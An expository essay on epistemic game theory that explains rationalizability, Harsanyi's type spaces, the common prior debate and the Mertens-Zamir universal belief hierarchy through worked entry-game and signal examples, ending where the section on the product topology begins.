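# Harsanyi types, universal type spaces and strategic topologies: when two players' private beliefs count as close

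## Games, best responses and rationalizable actions

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Often the people choosing also don't know some fact that affects what they stand to gain. For example, a bidder may not know how much oil lies under a field, or a firm may not know its rival's costs. Game theorists call the unknown fact the payoff state and write it θ. Each player needs a belief about θ. Each also needs a belief about what the others believe about θ, since that will affect what they do, then a belief about the others' beliefs about beliefs, and so on without end. In 1967 and 1968 the economist John Harsanyi showed how to represent this endless list as a single object, a player's "type". In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir built a space that contains every such type. In 2006 Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris proposed that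 two types are close when players of those types behave alike in every game. Their proposal requires a theory of how players behave and a definition of "close", and both are easiest to set up when no player is uncertain about the payoffs.

### Players, beliefs and best responses

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome; a player unsure of the outcome weighs the possible payoffs by their probabilities and gets an expected payoff. Everyone chooses at the same time. (Many authors write "strategy" where this account has "action". When each player moves only once, the two words mean the same thing.)

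The game below comes from EconPort's teaching page *Example of Iterated Deletion of Dominated Strategies*. The players are Row, who picks U or D, and Column, who picks L, M or R. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

A belief is a probability distribution over the other player's actions, and a best response to a belief is an action with the highest expected payoff under it. If Row assigns probability q to R, the expected payoff is 1 − q from U and 2q from D, so U is a best response when q is at most one third and D is a best response when q is at least one third. If Column assigns probability p to U, the expected payoff is 3(1 − p) from L, 1 + p from M and p from R. L is a best response when p is at most one half, and M is a best response when p is at least one half. R is never a best response,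 because the expected payoff from M is exactly 1 higher for every p.

An ε-best response is an action whose expected payoff is within ε of the highest available. At q = 0.33, U is worth 0.67 to Row and D is worth 0.66, so D is not a best response but it is a 0.01-best response. At q = 0.34, D is worth more than U. A shift of one percentage point in Row's belief has changed the best action, even though the two payoffs are nearly equal. When comparing two players whose beliefs differ slightly, it is therefore more informative to ask how much each would lose by choosing an action than whether the action is exactly optimal.

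### Which actions survive

A best response is a response to some belief, and so far any belief has been allowed. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out how far the assumption of rationality alone narrows the set of actions players might choose. Bernheim assumes that players treat one another's choices as uncertain events and maximise expected payoff under some probabilities. He also assumes that this is common certainty among them, meaning that everyone is certain of it, certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on without end. (He calls this "common knowledge".) The rationalizable actions are those consistent with both assumptions, and one finds them by deletion.

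In the game above, R is eliminated first. No belief makes it a best response, so a rational Column will not play it. This step assumes only that Column is rational. Now suppose Row is certain that Column is rational. Row must then set q, the probability of R, to zero, so U gives Row 1 and D gives 0, and D is eliminated. D is a best response when q is at least one third, but Row can no longer hold such a belief. L is eliminated last. It is a best response only if Column gives D a probability of at least one half, and a Column who is certain that Row is rational, and that Row is certain of Column's rationality, gives D probability zero. Against U, M gives Column 2 and L gives 0, so only U and M remain.

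Each round of deletion required one more level of certainty about rationality. *Rationalizability*, a lecture chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare, states the general rule. If the players are rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for enough levels to justify k rounds of deletion, then each player must choose an action that survives k rounds.

Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, define rationalizable actions by repeated deletion. Let S⁰ contain all actions of all players. For each k, let Sᵏ⁺¹ contain the actions that are best responses to some belief that gives probability one to the other players' actions in Sᵏ. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to every Sᵏ. With finitely many actions, the deletion must stop, and its order does not affect which actions remain.

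An action is a best response to no belief exactly when another action, or a random mixture of actions, "strictly dominates" it, meaning that it yields a higher expected payoff whatever the other players do. In each round, one can therefore check for strict dominance instead of checking every belief. For example, an action that always yields 1 is strictly dominated by a fair coin toss between two others, one yielding 3 if the opponent plays left and 0 if the opponent plays right, and the other yielding the reverse. The toss has an expected payoff of 1.5 in either case, although neither of the two actions dominates the first on its own.

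With three or more players, the definition must specify whether a player may believe that the others' actions are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives a game in which Charles has a middle action, y, that gives him a payoff of 2 if Ann and Bob play (u, l) or (d, r). If he assigns probability 1/2 to each of these pairs, y is his best response, since his other actions have an expected payoff of only 1.5. But y is not a best response to any belief that treats Ann's and Bob's choices as independent. Bernheim required independence on the ground that two people who choose separately cannot affect each other. Even so, Charles may think their choices are correlated because Ann and Bob grew up with the same habits, and Dekel and Siniscalchi allow such beliefs. When payoffs are uncertain, a similar choice about correlation determines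 whether two descriptions of the same beliefs can allow different play.

One can also delete only the actions that are not ε-best responses. In the Row and Column game, any ε below 1 still eliminates R, then D, then L. At ε = 1, R survives the first round, so D survives too, and because D survives, so does L. Each of these three actions therefore misses being rationalizable by exactly 1, which is more informative than knowing only that it is not rationalizable.

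In other games, no action is deleted. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a coordination game, Ann chooses u or d while Bob chooses l or r. Both get 1 at (u, l) or (d, r), and both get 0 otherwise. Ann can play u because she expects Bob to play l, which she expects because she thinks he expects u, and so on without end. A similar loop supports each of the other actions. Ann may follow one loop while Bob follows another, so that she plays u, he plays r, and both get 0. Even if the payoff at (u, l) is raised to 2 for each player, no action is deleted, since d is still a best response if Ann gives r a probability of two thirds or more.

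According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the usual problem with rationalizability is that the deletion tends to stop too early to predict much. When it does predict sharply, the prediction can depend on a great many layers. In the chapter's "beauty contest", players each name a number from 0 to 100 and lose the square of their distance from two thirds of the average. With two players, the highest surviving number halves every round, to 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and only 0 survives every round. In larger groups the number falls more slowly, so a given prediction needs more rounds. The prediction also depends on who is playing. If a tenth of the players would rather be far from the average, and everyone is certain of that, the only rationalizable number for the rest rises from 0 to about 16.7.

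### What equilibrium adds

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to what the others actually do. (U, M) is one. The coordination game has two, (u, l) and (d, r), and a third in "mixed" actions, where each player considers the other's two actions equally likely. Every action used in an equilibrium is rationalizable, but a combination of rationalizable actions need not be an equilibrium. If Ann plays u and Bob plays r, each is responding best to what they expect the other to do, but both expectations are wrong.

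Nash equilibrium also requires correct beliefs. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) observe that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others are choosing, the choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows almost immediately from the definition. More surprisingly, the players need not know that the others know their choices, or even that the others are rational. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example in which two players play an equilibrium although one assigns probability one half to the other being irrational. For mixed equilibria, they interpret the probabilities as each player's uncertainty about the other. The result for two players then requires them to know each other's payoffs, rationality and beliefs about play. With three or more players, the proof also requires common certainty of those beliefs and a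 common prior, which is a single probability distribution from which everyone's beliefs follow after they account for their own information.

Bernheim asks how anyone could know what another person is choosing at the same moment, and illustrates the problem with Thomas Schelling's puzzle of two people who must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Two natives go to Grand Central Station and two tourists go to the Empire State Building. But if a native is paired with a tourist and each knows the other's habit, no meeting place stands out. Bernheim also gives a game with four actions for each player, whose only equilibrium pays each player 3. Two other actions for each player are rationalizable, and players who use only those actions and outguess each other equally often average 3.5.

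Still, it is reasonable to assume correct beliefs in some settings. Bernheim accepts the assumption for players who have talked beforehand and agreed on an equilibrium, since nobody then gains by breaking the agreement. Dekel and Siniscalchi think that strategic reasoning alone cannot produce equilibrium, and that learning from experience may justify it better. Bernheim had rejected the appeal to repetition because players who know they will meet again are in a new, larger game, and nothing forces their choices in each meeting towards an equilibrium of the original game. This objection is strong when the same two players keep meeting, but much weaker for drivers on a road or traders in a large market, who learn from meeting many strangers and have little reason to think that today's choice will influence tomorrow's opponent.

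So equilibrium suits settled practices, while rationalizability suits single encounters without precedent and the study of beliefs themselves. If two players with different beliefs behave differently, a researcher would like to trace the difference to those beliefs, and assuming that the players have coordinated makes that harder.

### Distance, convergence and dense sets

A distance assigns a number to every pair of objects. The number is zero only if the two objects are the same, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third object is never shorter than going directly. A topology specifies only which sets count as neighbourhoods of each object, and this determines which sequences converge to which limits. For example, measuring in miles or kilometres gives different distances but the same topology.

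A sequence converges to a limit if, for any positive tolerance, all its terms from some point on are within that tolerance of the limit. The bounds in the beauty contest, 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, converge to 0 but never reach it. A set is dense in a space if every object in the space has members of the set as close to it as one likes. For example, the fractions are dense in the real numbers. No fraction equals the square root of 2, but the fractions 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on get as close to it as one likes.

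Whether a sequence converges depends on how closeness is defined, and for infinitely long objects two sensible definitions can lead to different answers. One example is a sequence of infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1, in which the nth list has n zeros followed by ones forever. If we compare the lists place by place, the sequence converges to the list of all zeros, because each place eventually becomes 0 and stays 0. If we instead measure the distance between two lists by the largest gap at any place, the sequence does not converge to the list of all zeros, because every list in the sequence still contains a 1 and is therefore at distance 1 from it.

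Whether a set is dense also depends on how closeness is measured. The lists that contain only zeros from some place on are dense when lists are compared place by place. For example, a list can get as close as we like to the list of all ones by starting with enough ones before the zeros begin. But if distance is the largest gap at any place, every list in this set is at distance 1 from the list of all ones.

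A player's beliefs about θ, beliefs about others' beliefs, and so on form an endless list. Comparing two such lists entry by entry makes sense if the distant entries hardly affect what the player does. But each step in deleting R, D and L used a further layer of belief, and a longer game of the same kind would use more layers.

Bernheim also had to choose a notion of closeness, for games rather than beliefs, when he asked how often rationality alone leads to equilibrium play. The answer depends on the players' best responses, so he called two games close when their best responses to every forecast are close and change similarly when the forecast changes slightly.

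The same analysis applies to beliefs about payoffs, as a small change to the Row and Column game shows. Suppose Row suspects that Column may have other payoffs, for which R is best whatever Row does. If Row gives this a probability above one third, D is Row's only best response. Now suppose Column in fact has the payoffs in the table, thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that Row's suspicion is that strong, and otherwise expects Row to play U. Column's best response is then L, the last action to be deleted earlier. If Column puts the chance at 49 per cent, the best response is M. These two Columns have the same payoffs and differ only in a belief about Row's belief. They choose differently, but either would lose just 0.04 by copying the other. If their beliefs instead matched for the first hundred layers and differed at the next, it would be much less obvious whether to count them as close.

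## Harsanyi's model: an entrant facing a rival of unknown strength

A player's best action can depend on what they believe about another player's beliefs, so a theory of games with unknown payoffs has to represent those beliefs. Before Harsanyi, game theorists worked almost entirely on games whose rules and payoffs every player knows. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called this a major deficiency, since people in economic, political and military conflicts often lack that knowledge. He blamed the slow progress on games with incomplete information on an infinite regress.

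The regress is the endless list of beliefs about beliefs that each player needs. Suppose two players know their own payoffs but not each other's. If they are Bayesian, meaning they represent all their uncertainty by probabilities, each player's first belief is a probability distribution over the other's payoff functions. The next is a distribution over such distributions, and so on. With n players, each must form n − 1 beliefs at the first order and (n − 1)² at the second. Mathematicians had learned to define these distributions rigorously, but Harsanyi expected any model built from them to be extremely cumbersome.

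### Letting chance draw the players

Harsanyi's own example is a price war between two firms. Neither firm knows the other's costs or financial resources, or how much the other has found out about its own. He collects everything about a firm that its rival may not know into one list, the firm's "attribute vector". Part of the list describes the firm's payoffs, including its costs and resources, and the rest describes its beliefs. Each possible value of the vector is a type of that firm, and each firm knows its own type but generally not its rival's.

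Players may also be unsure what their opponents can do, as when an army does not know how many guns the enemy has. Harsanyi reduces such cases to uncertainty about payoffs. A player who lacks an option behaves exactly like one who has it but would never use it because the payoff is so bad.

He then supposes that chance draws all the types at the start from a joint probability distribution. Every player knows the distribution but sees only their own type. They are like card players who know the deck and the rules but not each other's hands, and game theory already had methods for such games. Harsanyi argues that this substitution leaves each player's problem unchanged, because a Bayesian player uses a personal probability of 0.7 just as they would use a known chance of 0.7. Nobody has to write out the regress, because a belief about the other player's type is already a belief about that player's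 beliefs.

The lottery is a fiction, and Harsanyi acknowledged a drawback in each version of it. In the most lifelike version, chance picks the players themselves from populations of possible players, but the formal definition of a game requires the players' identities to be fixed at the outset. If chance instead draws the attributes of players who already exist, each player must exist for a moment without knowing their own costs or beliefs, which Harsanyi called unrealistic. Reinhard Selten suggested treating every type as a separate player and letting the lottery decide which of them are active. This avoids that moment of ignorance but adds fictitious players to the game. Harsanyi regarded all three versions as essentially equivalent.

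### Type spaces and Bayesian Nash equilibrium

In modern notation, a type space for two players has a set Θ of payoff states and, for each player i, a set of types Tᵢ and a map πᵢ that assigns to each type tᵢ a probability distribution over pairs (tⱼ, θ), where tⱼ is the other player's type. Harsanyi's version has no separate θ because he averages the payoffs over whatever no player knows, using each player's own probabilities, so that payoffs depend only on actions and types.

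To get a game, one adds a set of actions for each player and a payoff uᵢ(aᵢ, aⱼ, θ). A strategy σᵢ is a plan that specifies an action, or a random mixture of actions, for every type of player i. The strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every type tᵢ, each action that σᵢ(tᵢ) uses maximises

Σ πᵢ(tᵢ)[tⱼ, θ] · uᵢ(aᵢ, σⱼ(tⱼ), θ),

where the sum runs over all pairs (tⱼ, θ). Each type therefore best responds to the plans of the other player's types, weighted by how likely it considers them. In Part II, *Bayesian Equilibrium Points* (1968), Harsanyi showed that the Nash equilibria of the game with the lottery correspond to the equilibria of the original game. He also warned against treating a plan as a commitment that a player makes before the draw. Players can commit themselves only once they know their types, and in games where they bargain, ignoring this can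 give the wrong answer.

### The entry game

An entrant decides whether to enter a market while the incumbent decides whether to prepare for a fight. A low-cost entrant gains 1 by entering against an unprepared incumbent and loses 1 against a prepared one. Staying out yields 0, and a high-cost entrant never enters. A strong incumbent is always prepared. A weak incumbent can pay 1 to prepare, which saves it 2 if the entrant enters. The two types are independent, and the incumbent is weak with probability 0.7.

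Let p be the probability that the entrant is low-cost, x the probability that a low-cost entrant enters, and y the probability that a weak incumbent prepares. The weak incumbent expects entry with probability px, so its expected gain from preparing is 2px − 1. The low-cost entrant meets an unprepared incumbent with probability 0.7(1 − y) and a prepared one with probability 0.3 + 0.7y, so its expected gain from entering is 0.4 − 1.4y.

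If p is 0.4, the chance of entry cannot exceed 0.4, and a weak incumbent would lose at least 0.2 on average by preparing, so it does not prepare. The low-cost entrant can work this out, so it enters and expects to gain 0.4. Repeated deletion, applied to each type separately, gives the same answer in two rounds.

If p is 0.6, no pair of definite choices is stable. If low-cost entrants always enter, a weak incumbent gains 0.2 by preparing. But if weak incumbents always prepare, a low-cost entrant loses 1 on average by entering, so it stays out, and the incumbent then has no reason to prepare. In equilibrium, each must leave the other indifferent. The weak incumbent is indifferent when 0.6x = 1/2, so the low-cost entrant enters with probability 5/6. The low-cost entrant is indifferent when 0.4 − 1.4y = 0, so the weak incumbent prepares with probability 2/7. Deletion removes none of these actions,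 so these probabilities depend on the further assumption that each side correctly forecasts the other.

Costs are the same in both cases, and the low-cost entrant still thinks the incumbent is weak with probability 0.7. Its expected gain falls from 0.4 to 0 only because of a change in what it thinks the incumbent believes. A list of costs would describe the two low-cost entrants identically and omit the reason they behave differently.

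The switch happens at p = 1/2. As in the Row and Column game, a wrong choice near the switch reduces the payoff only slightly. At p = 0.49, for example, a weak incumbent that prepared anyway would lose 0.02.

So far p has been the same for every incumbent, and both sides have known it. Suppose instead that half of all entrants are low-cost and that a weak incumbent gets a report on the entrant's costs, which is right 60 per cent of the time. A weak incumbent whose report points to low costs is "alarmed", and one whose report points to high costs is "relaxed". Strong incumbents get no report. The entrant does not see the report, so chance now draws from this distribution:

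| | Strong | Weak, alarmed | Weak, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low-cost entrant** | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| **High-cost entrant** | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Dividing the entries in a type's row or column by their total gives that type's belief. The alarmed incumbent thinks the entrant is low-cost with probability 0.21/0.35 = 0.6, and the relaxed one thinks so with probability 0.4. The low-cost entrant assigns probability 0.3 to a strong incumbent, 0.42 to an alarmed one and 0.28 to a relaxed one. Each incumbent type has a belief about the entrant, so these probabilities also give the low-cost entrant's belief about the incumbent's belief. Beliefs of any higher order can be found the same way.

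If the relaxed incumbent does not prepare and the alarmed one prepares with probability y, entering is worth 0.4 − 0.84y to the low-cost entrant. In equilibrium, that entrant again enters with probability 5/6, and the alarmed incumbent prepares with probability 10/21. The relaxed incumbent does not prepare, because it expects entry with probability 1/3 and would lose 1/3 by preparing. The two incumbents have the same costs and face the same entrants but differ in their beliefs, so Harsanyi's attribute vector has to include beliefs to distinguish them.

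### When beliefs fit one distribution

In each of these entry games, every type's beliefs come from a single table of probabilities. Harsanyi calls such beliefs consistent, and the table is now called a common prior. Formally, a distribution μ over both players' types and θ is a common prior if πᵢ(tᵢ) equals μ conditional on tᵢ, for every type of every player.

Some type spaces have no common prior. In the simple entry game with p = 0.6, a common prior must assign a probability to each of the four pairings of an entrant type with an incumbent type, and the types' beliefs fix the ratios between pairings that share a type. The low-cost entrant thinks weak is 7/3 times as likely as strong, so the probability of low-cost and weak must be 7/3 times that of low-cost and strong. Multiplying by 4/6, from the weak incumbent's belief, gives the probability of high-cost and weak. Multiplying that by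 3/7, from the high-cost entrant's belief, gives high-cost and strong, and multiplying by 6/4, from the strong incumbent's belief, leads back to low-cost and strong. The product of the four ratios is exactly 1, so a common prior exists. If the high-cost entrant instead thought weak and strong were equally likely, its ratio would be 1 and the product would be 7/3, so no common prior could produce all four beliefs.

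This inconsistency doesn't affect anyone's play, because a high-cost entrant stays out whatever it believes. The definition of Bayesian Nash equilibrium still applies, since it uses only each type's own belief. Harsanyi noted that Selten's version of the lottery also works for inconsistent beliefs.

Other inconsistencies do affect play. Suppose weak incumbents put p at 0.6, but the low-cost entrant is certain that everyone puts it at 0.4, so it enters. A weak incumbent that knows of this mistake will prepare, gaining 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, and the entrant will lose 1. No common prior can give this incumbent positive probability, because the low-cost entrant is certain that no such incumbent exists, while the incumbent thinks a low-cost entrant is likely. Harsanyi wanted his theory to cover the exploitation of an opponent's errors, which Part II discusses.

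In Part III, *The Basic Probability Distribution of the Game* (1968), Harsanyi proved that a common prior, when it exists, is unique except in games where the types split into separate groups, each certain that the other groups are absent. The prior's weight on each group is then arbitrary, but it doesn't affect any type's beliefs. Harsanyi also argued for using a consistent model unless there is a special reason not to. He thought that an apparent inconsistency might be spurious, and that putting more into the attribute vectors might remove it.

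### Should players share a prior?

Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) contains the best-known defence of the common prior. Under this assumption, which Aumann also calls the Harsanyi doctrine, people's probabilities should differ only because their information and experience differ. The alarmed and relaxed incumbents, for example, disagree about the entrant because they have seen different reports, and each would have held the other's belief if it had seen the other's report instead.

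Aumann treats the players' actions as part of the state of the world, described from the standpoint of an outside observer who does not know what anyone will choose. He shows that if the players share a prior and each always maximises expected payoff given their information, their actions form a "correlated equilibrium". In such an equilibrium, a random draw determines which action is privately suggested to each player, and no player can raise their expected payoff by ignoring the suggestion.

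One of his examples is the game of chicken, in which two players each yield or stand firm. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither yields, both get 0. Chance picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, each with probability 1/3, and each player is told only their own move. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or stand firm, so yielding is worth 4 on average and standing firm 3.5. A player told to stand firm knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 instead of 6 by complying. On average each player gets 5, and no lottery over the game's Nash equilibria can give both players that much. Without a common prior, rational players could each be certain that the other will yield, so both could stand firm and get 0.

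Aumann concluded that a Bayesian must accept equilibrium in this sense, but his critics doubted that a Bayesian must accept the shared prior. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, points out that Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, the usual foundation for Bayesian decision-making, derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each person. Economists readily let people have different tastes, and they could let them have different probabilities for the same reason. Nothing in Savage's theory requires two people with the same information to agree. Aumann's rationale is most convincing where there is a record to learn from, as in a trade where everyone knows roughly how many entrants have had low costs. It is less convincing for the first firm to enter a new kind of market, which has no such record.

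Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, asks what the prior is supposed to describe. The model might represent what the players believe now, with the unrealised types included only to spell out what others consider possible. On this reading, a weak incumbent was always weak, and Gul argues that the stage before it learned this is meaningless, which leaves Aumann's assumption and conclusion without an interpretation. Alternatively, the prior might describe what players really believed at some earlier time, but Gul considers this distinctly un-Bayesian, partly because it requires players to have had beliefs about their own future actions. Harsanyi had admitted that the moment before players learn their types is unrealistic, but he thought it made little difference as long as one analysed each type's choice separately.

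Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, reply to this line of objection by characterising versions of the assumption for situations with no earlier stage. Going round the four cells showed why this is possible, since it used only the four types' present beliefs. A common prior can therefore be a meaningful property of beliefs even if nobody ever held it. This answers part of Gul's objection, but it doesn't give Morris a reason to think that real players' beliefs have the property.

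A more practical defence of common priors is that they limit what a theory can predict. Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, reports the common claim that "anything is possible" once priors may differ. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes this claim. The entry game also counts against it, because any weak incumbent that puts the chance of a low-cost entrant at 0.4 or less will not prepare, whatever prior anyone else has.

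It can also be very hard to tell from players' beliefs whether they share a prior. Suppose a model has finitely many states, and the players' priors differ but rule out the same states. Then for any number N, there is another finite model in which the players have a common prior and hold the same beliefs as in the first model, up to order N. A researcher who knew the players' first thousand orders of belief might still not know which model was right.

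### Who has to know the type space?

In Harsanyi's lottery, all the players know the distribution from which chance draws. If rational people with the same evidence must agree, they share a prior, but they may not know each other's priors, let alone have common certainty of them. In the game with reports, the entrant needs to know that the reports are right 60 per cent of the time, and the incumbent needs to know that the entrant knows this.

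Harsanyi sets up the game more carefully than many later summaries do. He takes the standpoint of one player and uses the payoff and belief functions that this player thinks everyone knows. The resulting game with a lottery is equivalent to the original for that player, but he notes that it need not be equivalent for anyone else. The mistaken entrant above reasons correctly from a model that no one else shares. We can predict what one player will do if that player takes the type space for granted. Predicting how two players' choices will fit together also requires knowing whether they take the same type space for granted.

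If they don't, the usual remedy is to enlarge the table. An incumbent that wonders whether the entrant overrates the reports can add a type of entrant that thinks they are right 80 per cent of the time. Aumann defines a state of the world as specifying everything any player might be uncertain about, including the other players' uncertainty, so doubts about the model only show that its states were incomplete. But the same question arises for the enlarged table, since the entrant may not know which types the incumbent has added. Harsanyi's papers leave open whether the enlarging can ever stop, and Mertens and Zamir built their space of all belief hierarchies to settle that question.

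## Mertens and Zamir's space of all belief hierarchies

In *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, Mertens and Zamir (1985) proved that there is a table of types containing every list of beliefs that anyone could hold, so a player who has this table never needs to add another type. Such a list is called a belief hierarchy, and the complete table is called the universal type space. Mertens and Zamir began with the payoff states alone, constructed every possible belief hierarchy about them, and showed that each hierarchy is a type in Harsanyi's sense.

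### One order of belief at a time

Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel published a simpler version of the construction in 1993, which Oyama (2015), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, sets out for two players. Write Δ(X) for the set of all probability distributions on a set X, and let X₀ be Θ, the set of payoff states. A player's first-order belief, δ₁, is a distribution on X₀. The other player has a first-order belief too, so there is now a pair of things to be uncertain about: the payoff state and the other player's belief about it. The set of all such pairs is X₁ = X₀ × Δ(X₀), and a second-order belief, δ₂, is a distribution on X₁. In general,

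Xₖ = Xₖ₋₁ × Δ(Xₖ₋₁),

and a belief of order k + 1 is a distribution on Xₖ. A belief hierarchy is an infinite list (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, …) with one entry from each of Δ(X₀), Δ(X₁), Δ(X₂) and so on, which makes it a point in the product of all these sets.

For example, suppose θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each player sees a private signal that equals θ with probability 0.8. The two signals are independent given θ. We call a player with signal 1 an optimist and a player with signal 0 a pessimist. In their first-order beliefs, the optimist assigns probability 0.8 to θ = 1, and the pessimist assigns it 0.2.

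To form a second-order belief, the optimist has to predict the other player's signal. If θ is 1, the other player is an optimist with probability 0.8. If θ is 0, that probability is 0.2. The optimist's second-order belief is therefore:

| | Other player gives θ = 1 probability 0.8 | Other player gives θ = 1 probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **θ = 1** | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| **θ = 0** | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The first column adds up to 0.68, the probability that the other player is also an optimist. The four cells contain more information than the row and column totals. If the optimist treated θ and the other player's belief as independent, they would calculate the probability that θ is 1 and the other player is an optimist as 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.544 instead of 0.64, and would undervalue an investment that pays only in that case.

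The pessimist's table is the mirror image, with probability 0.64 on θ = 0 and a fellow pessimist, 0.04 on θ = 1 and a fellow pessimist, and 0.16 on each of the other two cells.

A third-order belief concerns θ and the other player's first two orders of belief. In this example only two combinations of those orders are possible, the optimist's and the pessimist's, so the optimist's third-order belief has the same four probabilities as the table, but each column now represents both orders of belief. The first column stands for a player who assigns probability 0.8 to θ = 1 and 0.68 to facing an optimist, and the second for a player who assigns 0.2 to θ = 1 and 0.32 to facing an optimist. So the optimist expects the other player, on average, to put the chance of facing an optimist at 0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.56.

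The same calculation shows that a private signal has less influence on higher-order expectations. The optimist gives θ = 1 probability 0.8. She expects the other player's probability to be 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608, and she expects the other player's expectation of her own probability to be about 0.539. At higher orders, these expectations approach 0.5, the probability that both players started from.

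### Coherence, and where the assumptions enter

Many lists of distributions do not describe anyone's beliefs. The top row of the optimist's table adds up to 0.8, which matches the first-order belief. If the top row added up to 0.7 instead, the list would give two different probabilities for θ = 1. A hierarchy is coherent if it has no such conflict at any order, that is, if for every k ≥ 2 the distribution that δₖ implies on Xₖ₋₂ is δₖ₋₁. Mertens and Zamir also include players' beliefs about their own beliefs, so they require players to be certain of their own lower-order beliefs. Brandenburger and Dekel leave those beliefs out and don't need this condition.

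Because the distributions in a coherent hierarchy agree with one another, Kolmogorov's extension theorem implies that they are all marginals of exactly one distribution on the infinite product. Each coherent hierarchy therefore corresponds to exactly one distribution over θ and the other player's entire hierarchy.

The theorem does not hold for arbitrary sets, so Brandenburger and Dekel assume that Θ is a "Polish" space. This means it has a countable dense set and a distance under which every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit. The real numbers and all finite sets are Polish. If Θ is Polish, so is every Xₖ, and the theorem applies to the whole hierarchy.

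Mertens and Zamir assume instead that Θ is compact, which for a set of real numbers means that it is bounded and contains all its limits. Then Δ(Θ) is also compact, and so are the sets at every later order. They use this to prove that a player with coherent beliefs up to order k can always extend them to order k + 1. They consider the assumption mild, even if Θ has to include everything about the game that a player might not know, such as every player's payoff function. Bounded payoffs can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the set of all such functions is compact.

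A coherent player may still think that the other player is incoherent. For example, a player might give positive probability to an opponent whose first-order belief in θ = 1 is 0.8 and whose second-order belief implies a probability of 0.7. No single distribution represents that opponent's beliefs, so the opponent is not a type. Brandenburger and Dekel remove such cases step by step. Let T¹ be the set of coherent hierarchies. T² contains the members of T¹ that give probability one to the other player's hierarchy being in T¹, T³ contains those that give probability one to its being in T², and so on. The hierarchies that belong to all of these sets form T*. Players with these hierarchies are coherent and have common certainty of coherence.

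The main result is that T* is equivalent to Δ(Θ × T*). The hierarchies in T* correspond one-to-one with the distributions over the payoff state and the other player's hierarchy, and the correspondence is continuous in both directions. With n players, the distributions are over θ and the hierarchies of the n − 1 others. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) extends the construction to large games, where players have beliefs about how first-order beliefs are distributed in the population.

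Harsanyi had defined types by their beliefs about types, which looks circular. Mertens and Zamir get the same relation from a construction that starts with θ alone. Their construction also shows that a type space doesn't have to be enlarged beyond T*. If an entrant suspects that the incumbent has added types to the table, the entrant has beliefs about the incumbent's beliefs, and T* already contains the hierarchy that describes them. Players also don't have to be certain of any particular table, because each hierarchy determines a belief about θ and the other player.

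The drawback of the space is its size. Even with two payoff states, a first-order belief can be any number from 0 to 1, a second-order belief is a distribution on two copies of that interval, and a third-order belief is a distribution over such distributions. *Data as Commodity* (2025), a paper on the pricing of information, calls the space the correct general answer but useless for computation. In practice, researchers work with small parts of it.

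### A small type space inside the universal one

Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, give a general method for turning types into hierarchies. The first-order belief of a type tᵢ assigns to each θ the sum of πᵢ(tᵢ)[tⱼ, θ] over all the other player's types tⱼ. For higher-order beliefs, they group the other player's types by their lower-order beliefs and add up the probabilities within each group.

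The recipe turns the optimist into a hierarchy h₁ and the pessimist into a hierarchy h₀. As a distribution over Θ × T*, h₁ puts probability 0.64 on (1, h₁), 0.16 on (1, h₀), 0.04 on (0, h₁) and 0.16 on (0, h₀). Both h₁ and h₀ put probability zero on the rest of T*, so the set {h₀, h₁}, taken for both players, is a belief-closed subset of the universal type space, meaning that every type in it gives probability one to the other player's type being in it too. {h₁} is not belief-closed, because an optimist gives probability 0.32 to meeting a pessimist.

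A modeller who assumes that everyone knows the type space is in effect choosing a belief-closed subset. Within {h₀, h₁}, there is common certainty that each player is one of these two types, and hence that the signals are right 80 per cent of the time. A player who suspects that the other trusts the signals more than that has a hierarchy outside {h₀, h₁}, in some larger belief-closed subset.

A type is finite if it belongs to a belief-closed subset with finitely many types. One can test this by listing the types it considers possible, then the types those consider possible, and so on, and checking whether the list stops growing. For h₁ it stops at once. The test has to use hierarchies because a type space can contain redundant types, which differ in name but have the same hierarchy. If both players also saw a coin toss unrelated to θ, each would have four types but still only two hierarchies.

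Mertens and Zamir also show that players can tell from their own type whether everyone's beliefs fit a common prior. If they do, each player can calculate the prior, and assigns probability zero to having made a mistake. An optimist, for example, can work out that h₀ and h₁ are the only possible types, write down what each believes, and check the ratios between the cells as in the entry game. Players can use their whole belief hierarchy, unlike a researcher who knows only finitely many orders of belief.

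### The product topology

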